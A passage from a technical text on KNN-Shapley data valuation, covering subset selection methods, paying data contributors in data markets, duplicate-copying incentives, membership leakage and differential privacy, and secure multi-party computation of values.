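People were shrinking nearest-neighbour training sets long before data valuation existed. Peter Hart's condensed nearest neighbour rule, from 1968, looks for a consistent subset, meaning one that classifies every training point correctly with K = 1:

1. Move one training point into an empty store.
2. Go through the remaining points one by one, and classify each by its nearest neighbour in the store. If the prediction is wrong, move the point into the store.
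3. Repeat step 2 until a complete pass moves nothing.

With A1, A2 and B1, the rule might start with A1. It skips A2, which A1 classifies correctly, then stores B1, which A1 misclassifies, so it ends with the best pair, A1 and B1. It keeps one of the ten interchangeable points, and just two of the 900 legitimate and 100 spam emails in the earlier example, where the two classes are clearly separate.

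Real classes overlap more, but IEEE Systems, Man and Cybernetics Magazine (2020) describes the reduction as usually very good. The rule isn't guaranteed to find the smallest consistent subset, and its result depends on the order of the points. *Fast Nearest Neighbor Condensation for Large Data Sets Classification* (Angiulli, 2007) explains that finding the smallest one is computationally hard and introduces a faster method of condensing large datasets.

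The rule needs no validation set, but it assumes that every label is right. Suppose one photo among many of dogs is mislabelled "fish". The nearest photo in the store is probably a dog, so the rule classifies the mislabelled photo as a dog, counts this as an error and stores it. It then misclassifies the dogs closest to that photo and has to store some of them too. Cleaning therefore has to come first, either with Wilson's editing rule, which deletes points whose labels don't match their neighbours' labels, or by inspecting the points with the lowest Shapley values.

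A consistent subset is also not guaranteed to classify accurately on new data or with a larger K. With K = 5, both remaining emails in the spam example would vote on every new message, and each class would get one vote.

### Greedy selection

Greedy selection builds a subset by repeatedly adding the point that improves it most. It accounts for redundancy because each candidate's score is what it would add to the points already chosen. In the example, A1 raises the utility by 0.75. A2 would then add nothing and B1 would add 0.25, so the next point added is B1.

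Greedy selection is guaranteed to find a subset with at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the utility of the best subset of the same size if the utility meets two conditions. Adding a point must never lower the utility, and the utility must be submodular, which means that a point adds at least as much to a small set as to any larger set that contains the small one.

The KNN utility generally isn't submodular. Suppose K = 1 and the set contains one distant point with the right label. Adding a nearer point with the right label changes nothing. But if the set also contains a point with the wrong label at a distance between those two, adding the nearest point raises the utility from 0 to 1. The same point adds more to the larger set, which can't happen with a submodular utility. Greedy selection is still practical because each score is quick to compute, but the 63% guarantee doesn't apply.

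Chi and colleagues use a simpler utility that is submodular. They link a training point to a validation point if the two have the same label and are within a chosen distance. The utility of a subset is the share of validation points linked to at least one of its members. They score the target model on random subsets and choose the distance at which this coverage best predicts the scores. A mislabelled point adds little coverage because its neighbours have other labels, but the utility doesn't subtract anything for the harm the point does.

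In the paper's tests, the coverage method reached 80% accuracy on a dataset of handwritten digits with 25 training points, about half as many as the other methods needed. With 500 points, the differences were small. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 82.8% for coverage and 82.0% for Shapley values. Another test compared ways of choosing 10,000 of 200,000 examples for fine-tuning the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The average score on three benchmarks was 63.9% with a version of the coverage method, 62.9% with a strong method that scores each example separately by similarity, and 62.8% with random selection.

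Other submodular utilities need no validation set. *Submodularity in Data Subset Selection and Active Learning* (2015) connects the likelihood function of a nearest-neighbour classifier with submodularity and treats choosing its training data as a submodular problem. One such utility adds up each training point's similarity to the closest chosen point of its own class. A good subset then has points close to every part of the original training set, including parts that a small validation set might miss.

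Another approach, which needs less computation, is to keep an existing ranking and add a penalty for similarity. *ViCoR* (2026), a method for selecting medical training data that combine images and text, scores each example separately and keeps more high-scoring candidates than the final subset needs. It then picks examples one at a time, trading off each candidate's score against its similarity to the examples already chosen. The same procedure would work with KNN-Shapley values, but the user has to choose how much weight to give similarity.

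### Keeping the validation points separate

Averaging over the validation set hides which validation points a training point helps with. The KNN recursion computes a separate value for every pair of training and validation points before averaging, so getting this information takes no extra computation. In the example, A1 and A2 each have a value of 1/2 for the three class-a validation points and 0 for the remaining one, while B1 has 0 for those three and 1 for the remaining one.

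NASH, the method that *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* proposes, uses these separate values to choose a subset $S$ that maximises

$$\sum_{v}\left[1 - \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i^{(v)}\Big)\right]$$

where $\phi_i^{(v)}$ is the value of training point $i$ for validation point $v$. The curve flattens as the inner sum grows, so more help for a validation point that already has plenty counts for little. A greedy search then adds one training point at a time.

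The parameter $\lambda$ controls how quickly the curve flattens. With A1, A2 and B1, the search always starts with A1 or A2, and it then picks B1 only if $\lambda$ is above about 1.39. With a smaller $\lambda$, it picks the redundant pair A1 and A2, just as selection by averaged values does. In the paper's experiments, the results were not very sensitive to $\lambda$. NASH beat both random selection and ordinary Shapley selection at every subset size on clean data, and it still beat Shapley selection when some labels were wrong. The search took under a minute to choose 10,000 of 20,000 training points with 5,000 validation points. But the reported results are validation accuracies, and a method that tries to satisfy individual validation points may partly be fitting that particular set.

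Brajovic and colleagues have a similar method, Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization (CDVM), which they tested on separate data. CDVM also starts from a table with one value for each pair of training and validation points. It then chooses a subset of fixed size with a high total value, but subtracts a penalty for each validation point whose total exceeds a limit. An ordinary linear programming solver finds an approximate solution.

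They kept between 5% and 30% of the training data on six datasets and averaged the test accuracy over 25 runs. These are the results for three of the datasets:

| Dataset | Share kept | Random | Highest Banzhaf values | CDVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 0.573 | 0.592 | 0.598 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.315 | 0.332 | 0.431 |
| Pol | 30% | 0.759 | 0.716 | 0.786 |
| Pol | 5% | 0.668 | 0.557 | 0.752 |
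| Nomao | 30% | 0.865 | 0.791 | 0.855 |
| Nomao | 5% | 0.789 | 0.664 | 0.833 |

On Pol and Nomao, keeping the points with the highest Banzhaf values was clearly worse than keeping random ones. CDVM uses the same kind of values, so its advantage comes from how it combines them. With default settings, it beat every other method in 24 of the 36 combinations of dataset and size. It spends most of its computing time training 5,000 models to fill the table. For a KNN classifier, the recursion would fill the table without training any models.

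The best subset also depends on how much data one plans to keep. Larger CDVM subsets mostly, but not entirely, contained the smaller ones. In an extreme case, Brajovic and colleagues chose the best subsets for keeping 15%, 10% and 5% of the data, and accuracy collapsed when they kept slightly more or less than the planned amount. Someone who has chosen a good 10% and later needs only 5% should therefore run the selection again on the full training set.

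## Paying contributors and protecting their privacy

Jia and colleagues developed their algorithm to divide a buyer's payment among the people who supply the data. They were building a clinical data market and describe a trial at Stanford Hospital in which patients upload encrypted medical records. A buyer chooses a group of patients, trains a model on their records and makes a payment that goes to the patients. Data markets at the time typically set a fixed price for all or part of a dataset, which doesn't determine how several contributors should split the money.

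### Turning values into money

Shapley values are shares of utility, so paying sellers requires converting them into money. Jia and colleagues assume that revenue is $a\,v(S) + b$, with $a$ and $b$ taken from market research. They conclude from additivity that seller $i$ should get $a\phi_i + b$.

Under this formula, every seller receives $b$, although the buyer pays it only once. Suppose there are 1,000 sellers, the model's utility is 0.9, $a$ is \$10,000 and $b$ is \$500. The buyer pays \$9,500, but the sellers are owed \$509,000 in total.

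Additivity lets us value the two parts of the revenue separately, but we must also divide the fixed part among the sellers. If the buyer pays $b$ for any non-empty dataset, the first seller to arrive brings in that money. Each seller arrives first in $1/N$ of the orders, so the correct payment is $a\phi_i + b/N$. With the corrected utility, the values add up only to the improvement over a random guess, so each seller should get a further $a/(CN)$ if the buyer pays nothing for an empty dataset.

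Negative values are harder to turn into payments. In the earlier example with K = 2, the four points have values of 1/3, −1/6, 1/3 and 0. If the buyer pays \$300 and the market divides it in proportion to these values, the first and third owners each receive \$200, the second owes \$100, and the fourth receives nothing. Few people would contribute data if they might have to pay. Raising the negative payment to zero brings the total to \$400, which is \$100 more than the buyer paid. The market could reduce the two positive payments to \$150 each, but the payments would then no longer be proportional to the Shapley values.

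The conversion also requires revenue to rise linearly with utility. If a hospital pays only for a model that is at least 90% accurate, we can't value the data for each validation point separately and average the results, so the fast recursion no longer applies.

### Paying the analyst

A buyer may also need an analyst to train the model. Jia and colleagues add the analyst to the game as an extra player. Data without the analyst has a utility of zero, and so does the analyst without data. Any other group has the KNN utility of its data. For a training set of at least K points, the sellers' values follow a new recursion:

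$$\phi_N = \frac{K+1}{2N(N+1)}\,c_N, \qquad \phi_i = \phi_{i+1} + \frac{c_i - c_{i+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{k(k+1)}{2i(i+1)}, \quad k = \min(K,i)$$

The analyst gets the rest of the utility. The calculation takes no longer than before.

With the original utility, the analyst always gets at least half of the full utility. When the analyst arrives, the data already present becomes useful, and the analyst gets credit for its utility. Each of the K nearest points arrives before the analyst in half of the arrival orders and votes whenever it is present. The analyst's average credit is therefore at least half of the full utility, and correctly labelled points farther away add to it.

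The share can be much larger than half. If every label is right, it is

$$1 - \frac{K+1}{2(N+1)}$$

With 1,000 sellers and K = 5, the analyst gets 99.7%, leaving each seller about three cents from a \$10,000 sale. In Jia and colleagues' test on photos of dogs and fish, the analyst's value likewise rose and the average contributor's value fell as more contributors joined.

They regard the analyst's large share as an incentive to train a good model. But the share depends on assuming that nobody else could do the analyst's work. If only the K nearest points have correct labels, a single analyst gets half of the utility, while two interchangeable analysts would get a third between them. The assumption is hard to justify for a KNN classifier, where training only means storing the data.

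### Sellers with several points

A hospital may contribute thousands of records and can withdraw them all at once. Its Shapley value as a single player is generally not the sum of its records' values. Suppose K = 1, one seller has two training points, another has one, and all three points have the validation point's label. Each point has a value of 1/3, so the first seller's points add up to 2/3. But if each seller is treated as a single player, each gets 1/2, because either seller's data alone is enough for a perfect prediction.

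With K = 1, computing the sellers' values is easy, because only the nearest point from each seller can affect a prediction. After finding those points, the program runs the usual recursion on them. For $M$ sellers, this takes $O(M\log M)$ time per validation point.

With a larger K, one seller can supply several of the voters, and the exact method takes $O(M^K)$ time for M sellers. The K voters come from at most K sellers, so the program evaluates each possible group of voters. Adding a seller whose points are all farther away than those K voters changes nothing, so the program counts the larger groups of sellers that produce the same voters. With 100 sellers and K = 5, there are about 75 million sets of five sellers for each validation point.

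Jia and colleagues recommend Monte Carlo estimation when K and the number of sellers are large. In their test with K = 2, they divided a fixed number of training points among more and more sellers. The exact method slowed considerably, while the Monte Carlo method took about the same time because it still inserted the same number of points.

### The copying problem

If a market pays for each point separately, a seller can earn more by submitting the same data twice. Suppose K = 1 and two sellers each have one point with the right label. Each gets 1/2. If one seller adds an exact copy, there are three interchangeable points worth 1/3 each, and the copier gets 2/3. With nine copies, the copier gets 10/11. The model's predictions don't improve, so the copier's whole gain comes out of the other seller's share.

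Any rule that pays identical points equally and always distributes the full sum has this problem. Treating each seller as one player fixes it in this example, but only if the market can stop people from registering twice.

With a larger K, a seller can earn more by copying a point, even under a single name. Suppose K = 2 and the same two sellers each start with one correct point. Under the original utility, one point alone scores 1/2 and two points score 1, so each seller's share is 1/2. If one seller adds a copy, that seller's two points score 1 without the other seller's point, and the copying seller's share rises to 3/4.

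The corrected utility removes this gain because a single correct point already scores 1, but copying can still raise a seller's value in other cases. Suppose there are two classes and a third seller, whose point is farther away and has a wrong label. The two helpful sellers then each have a value of 5/12. If the seller with the nearest point copies it, that seller's value rises to 1/2 and the other helpful seller's value falls to 1/4, although the full model still scores 1. The copy improves the score only when the group consists of the copying seller and the seller with the wrong label, because there it displaces the wrong vote.

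In 2019, Anish Agarwal, Munther Dahleh and Tuhin Sarkar proposed a remedy that reduces a seller's Shapley value more when the data are more similar to other sellers' data. In the example with K = 1, suppose having an exact copy halves a point's value and the two original points count as dissimilar. The copier's two points then get 1/6 each, or 1/3 in total, so copying loses money. But the honest seller's payment also falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and a third of the money remains undistributed.

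The penalty can also affect sellers who copied nothing. If two patients happen to have identical records, each gets 1/4 instead of 1/2. Deleting duplicates before computing the values has the same problem, and a copier can avoid an exact-match check by changing the data slightly.

The Banzhaf value also removes the profit from copying in this example. Each of the two original points has a Banzhaf value of 1/2. After one copy, each of the three points has a value of 1/4, so the copier still gets 1/2. After two copies, the copier gets only 3/8. But the honest seller again loses money, and the payments don't add up to the full sum. If the market scales up the Banzhaf values to pay out the full sum, the seller who made one copy gets 2/3, just as with the Shapley value.

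### What a value reveals about other people

Data values always depend on the rest of the dataset, so telling contributors their exact values can reveal private information. In the example with K = 1, when a copy lowers a seller's value from 1/2 to 1/3, the seller can infer that there are two other matching points. In a dataset of patients with a particular disease, learning that someone's record is included can reveal their diagnosis.

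Wang and colleagues tested an attack that uses KNN-Shapley values to infer whether a particular record was in a dataset of 200 points. Across nine datasets and eight choices of K, the attack's AUROC ranged from 0.50, no better than guessing, to 0.77. It was above 0.7 in two cases, both with K = 1, and only slightly above 0.5 in many others. The leak was usually small, but the researchers present the attack as a proof of concept and don't claim it is the best possible.

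Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise. It requires that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor is about 1.1.

The amount of noise depends on the most that one record could change the result. For the original KNN-Shapley value and a single validation point, Wang and colleagues show that this maximum is $1/(K(K+1))$, or 1/30 when K = 5. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, the standard method then adds noise with a standard deviation above 1. No value can be larger than 1/5, and most are far smaller, so the noise hides them.

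Computing the values on a small random sample reduces the noise needed, because any one record is unlikely to be in the sample. But KNN-Shapley then needs a separate calculation for each contributor. With a 1% sample, Wang and colleagues found that this took about 30 times as long as adding noise without sampling.

### Threshold KNN

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the classifier to threshold KNN, in which every training point within a fixed distance votes. Whether a point votes doesn't depend on the other training points, so no sorting is necessary. The utility is the fraction of voting points with the correct label, or $1/C$ if no points vote.

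A training point beyond the threshold has a value of zero. For a point $i$ within it, let $n$ be the number of points within the threshold, including $i$, and let $q_i$ be the share of right labels among the others. Their formula then simplifies to

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\left[\,c_i - \frac{1}{C} + \left(\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}\right)(c_i - q_i)\right]$$

When $n = 1$, only $c_i - 1/C$ remains. This is the corrected KNN-Shapley value for a training set in which every point always votes.

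Wang and colleagues compute each training point's value from three counts over the other training points: how many there are, how many are within the threshold, and how many of those have the right label. One pass through the data gives the counts for the whole training set, and subtracting a point's own contribution gives the counts for that point. Computing all the values therefore takes $O(N)$ time per validation point, compared with $O(N\log N)$ for ordinary KNN. In their tests, their method was about 30% faster on large training sets.

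The total number of training points cancels out of the formula because points beyond the threshold never change the utility. Two counts are therefore enough, and protecting two instead of three would reduce the noise needed by about 18%.

Counts are easy to protect because one record can change each of them by at most 1. The server adds noise to the counts once and uses the noisy counts to compute every contributor's value. Contributors who compare their values therefore learn no more about anyone else than the noisy counts reveal. The noise is essential because threshold KNN values also leaked membership without it. A membership attack reached an AUROC of up to 0.80 on the values without noise, but did about as well as guessing when noise was added.

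### How much accuracy the noise costs

Wang and colleagues measured how well the private values identified flipped labels. They used a 1% sample for threshold KNN and tried ordinary KNN-Shapley both with and without sampling. These are the AUROCs for five of their 13 datasets:

| Dataset | Threshold KNN, no noise | Threshold KNN, ε = 0.1 | KNN-Shapley, ε = 0.1 | KNN-Shapley with sampling, ε = 0.1 |
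|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2DPlanes | 0.919 | 0.883 | 0.490 | 0.733 |
| CPU | 0.946 | 0.932 | 0.490 | 0.881 |
| Wind | 0.889 | 0.861 | 0.489 | 0.836 |
| AG News | 0.956 | 0.725 | 0.491 | not tested |
| DBPedia | 0.981 | 0.652 | 0.499 | not tested |

The private version of threshold KNN lost little accuracy on the first three datasets, probably in part because the noise affects only the information about other contributors. The server still uses each contributor's exact record to check whether its label matches those of nearby validation points, and this check alone reveals many errors.

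The results for the two text datasets, AG News and DBPedia, were much worse. Weakening the privacy guarantee hardly helped on DBPedia, where the AUROC was still only 0.657 with $\varepsilon = 1$. The small sample may be part of the problem, since 1% of this dataset is about 100 texts from 14 classes.

Threshold KNN did less well in a different test, even without noise. *On the Inflation of KNN-Shapley Value* used the default threshold and removed every training point with a negative value. KNN accuracy fell on seven of the eight datasets with a usable result, from 0.963 to 0.664 on MNIST, for example. It rose only on SST-2, from 0.727 to 0.798. The method gave no meaningful result on CIFAR-10, although Wang and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 0.957 for finding flipped labels on that dataset with the same default.

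The two papers measure different things, since values can rank training points well without zero being a good cut-off. The same threshold can also include very different numbers of neighbours in different embeddings. All points with the same label get the same value if the threshold is so wide that every training point votes on every validation point, and all values are zero if it is so narrow that none do.

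Wang and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold that gives the classifier the best validation accuracy. This is a sensible precaution, but if a market uses private records to choose the threshold, its privacy guarantee has to cover that choice.

The guarantee protects a contributor's record only when other contributors see their own values. The contributor's own value still depends on the exact record, so a public list of everyone's values would not have the same protection. Payments based on noisy values also depend partly on chance and generally don't add up to the full sum. Wang and colleagues leave the effect on fairness to future work.

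### Valuing data without a trusted party

Wang and colleagues' differentially private method still requires a server that sees everyone's data. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the server with secure multi-party computation. Each participant splits its data into random-looking shares and distributes them among the group. The participants calculate with the shares and combine only the final results, so nobody sees anyone else's data.

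Peng and colleagues mainly want buyers to be able to learn how useful a dataset is before paying for it. A buyer who sees the data first can copy it instead of paying, but if the seller only reports the data's utility, they have a reason to exaggerate it. In their economic model, a reliable signal of utility before the sale helps sellers avoid underpricing good data and helps buyers avoid purchases they would regret.

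A dishonest seller could alter a secret share during the calculation to raise the result, so the protocol attaches secret check values to the shares. These values no longer match if someone tampers with the shares. A seller could also submit better data for the calculation than for the sale. To prevent this, the seller first publishes a hash, a short fingerprint of the dataset, and the participants recompute it from the shares.

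Recomputing the hash of a large dataset takes a long time, so Peng and colleagues also offer a spot check. If the dataset has $k$ blocks and the seller has falsified $t$ of them, checking $c$ random blocks detects the fraud with probability

$$1 - \left(\frac{k-t}{k}\right)^c$$

If a tenth of the blocks are false, 44 checks are enough for a 99% chance of detection. But the hash shows only that the seller used the same data throughout, not that the records are genuine.

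When there are several sellers, the protocol computes KNN-Shapley values on the shares. Sorting is the difficult step, because the order of operations must not reveal which training points are closest. Peng and colleagues use radix sort, which processes the distances one bit at a time and needs fewer operations than the usual method for secret data. They also skip the square root when computing distances, since it doesn't affect the ranking.

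Secure computation hides the data during the calculation, but the final values can still leak information about other contributors. A market without a trusted party would therefore need differential privacy as well, and Wang and colleagues recommend combining the two. It would still need a remedy for copying.

The evidence for practical use is limited. Peng and colleagues tested their protocols in a simulation with three sellers and one buyer on a single machine. Wang and colleagues cite the Mayo Clinic's health data platform as an example of a market where patients need fair compensation, and Jia and colleagues planned to add their algorithm to the clinical market they were building. None of the three papers reports a working market that has paid contributors according to their KNN-Shapley values.
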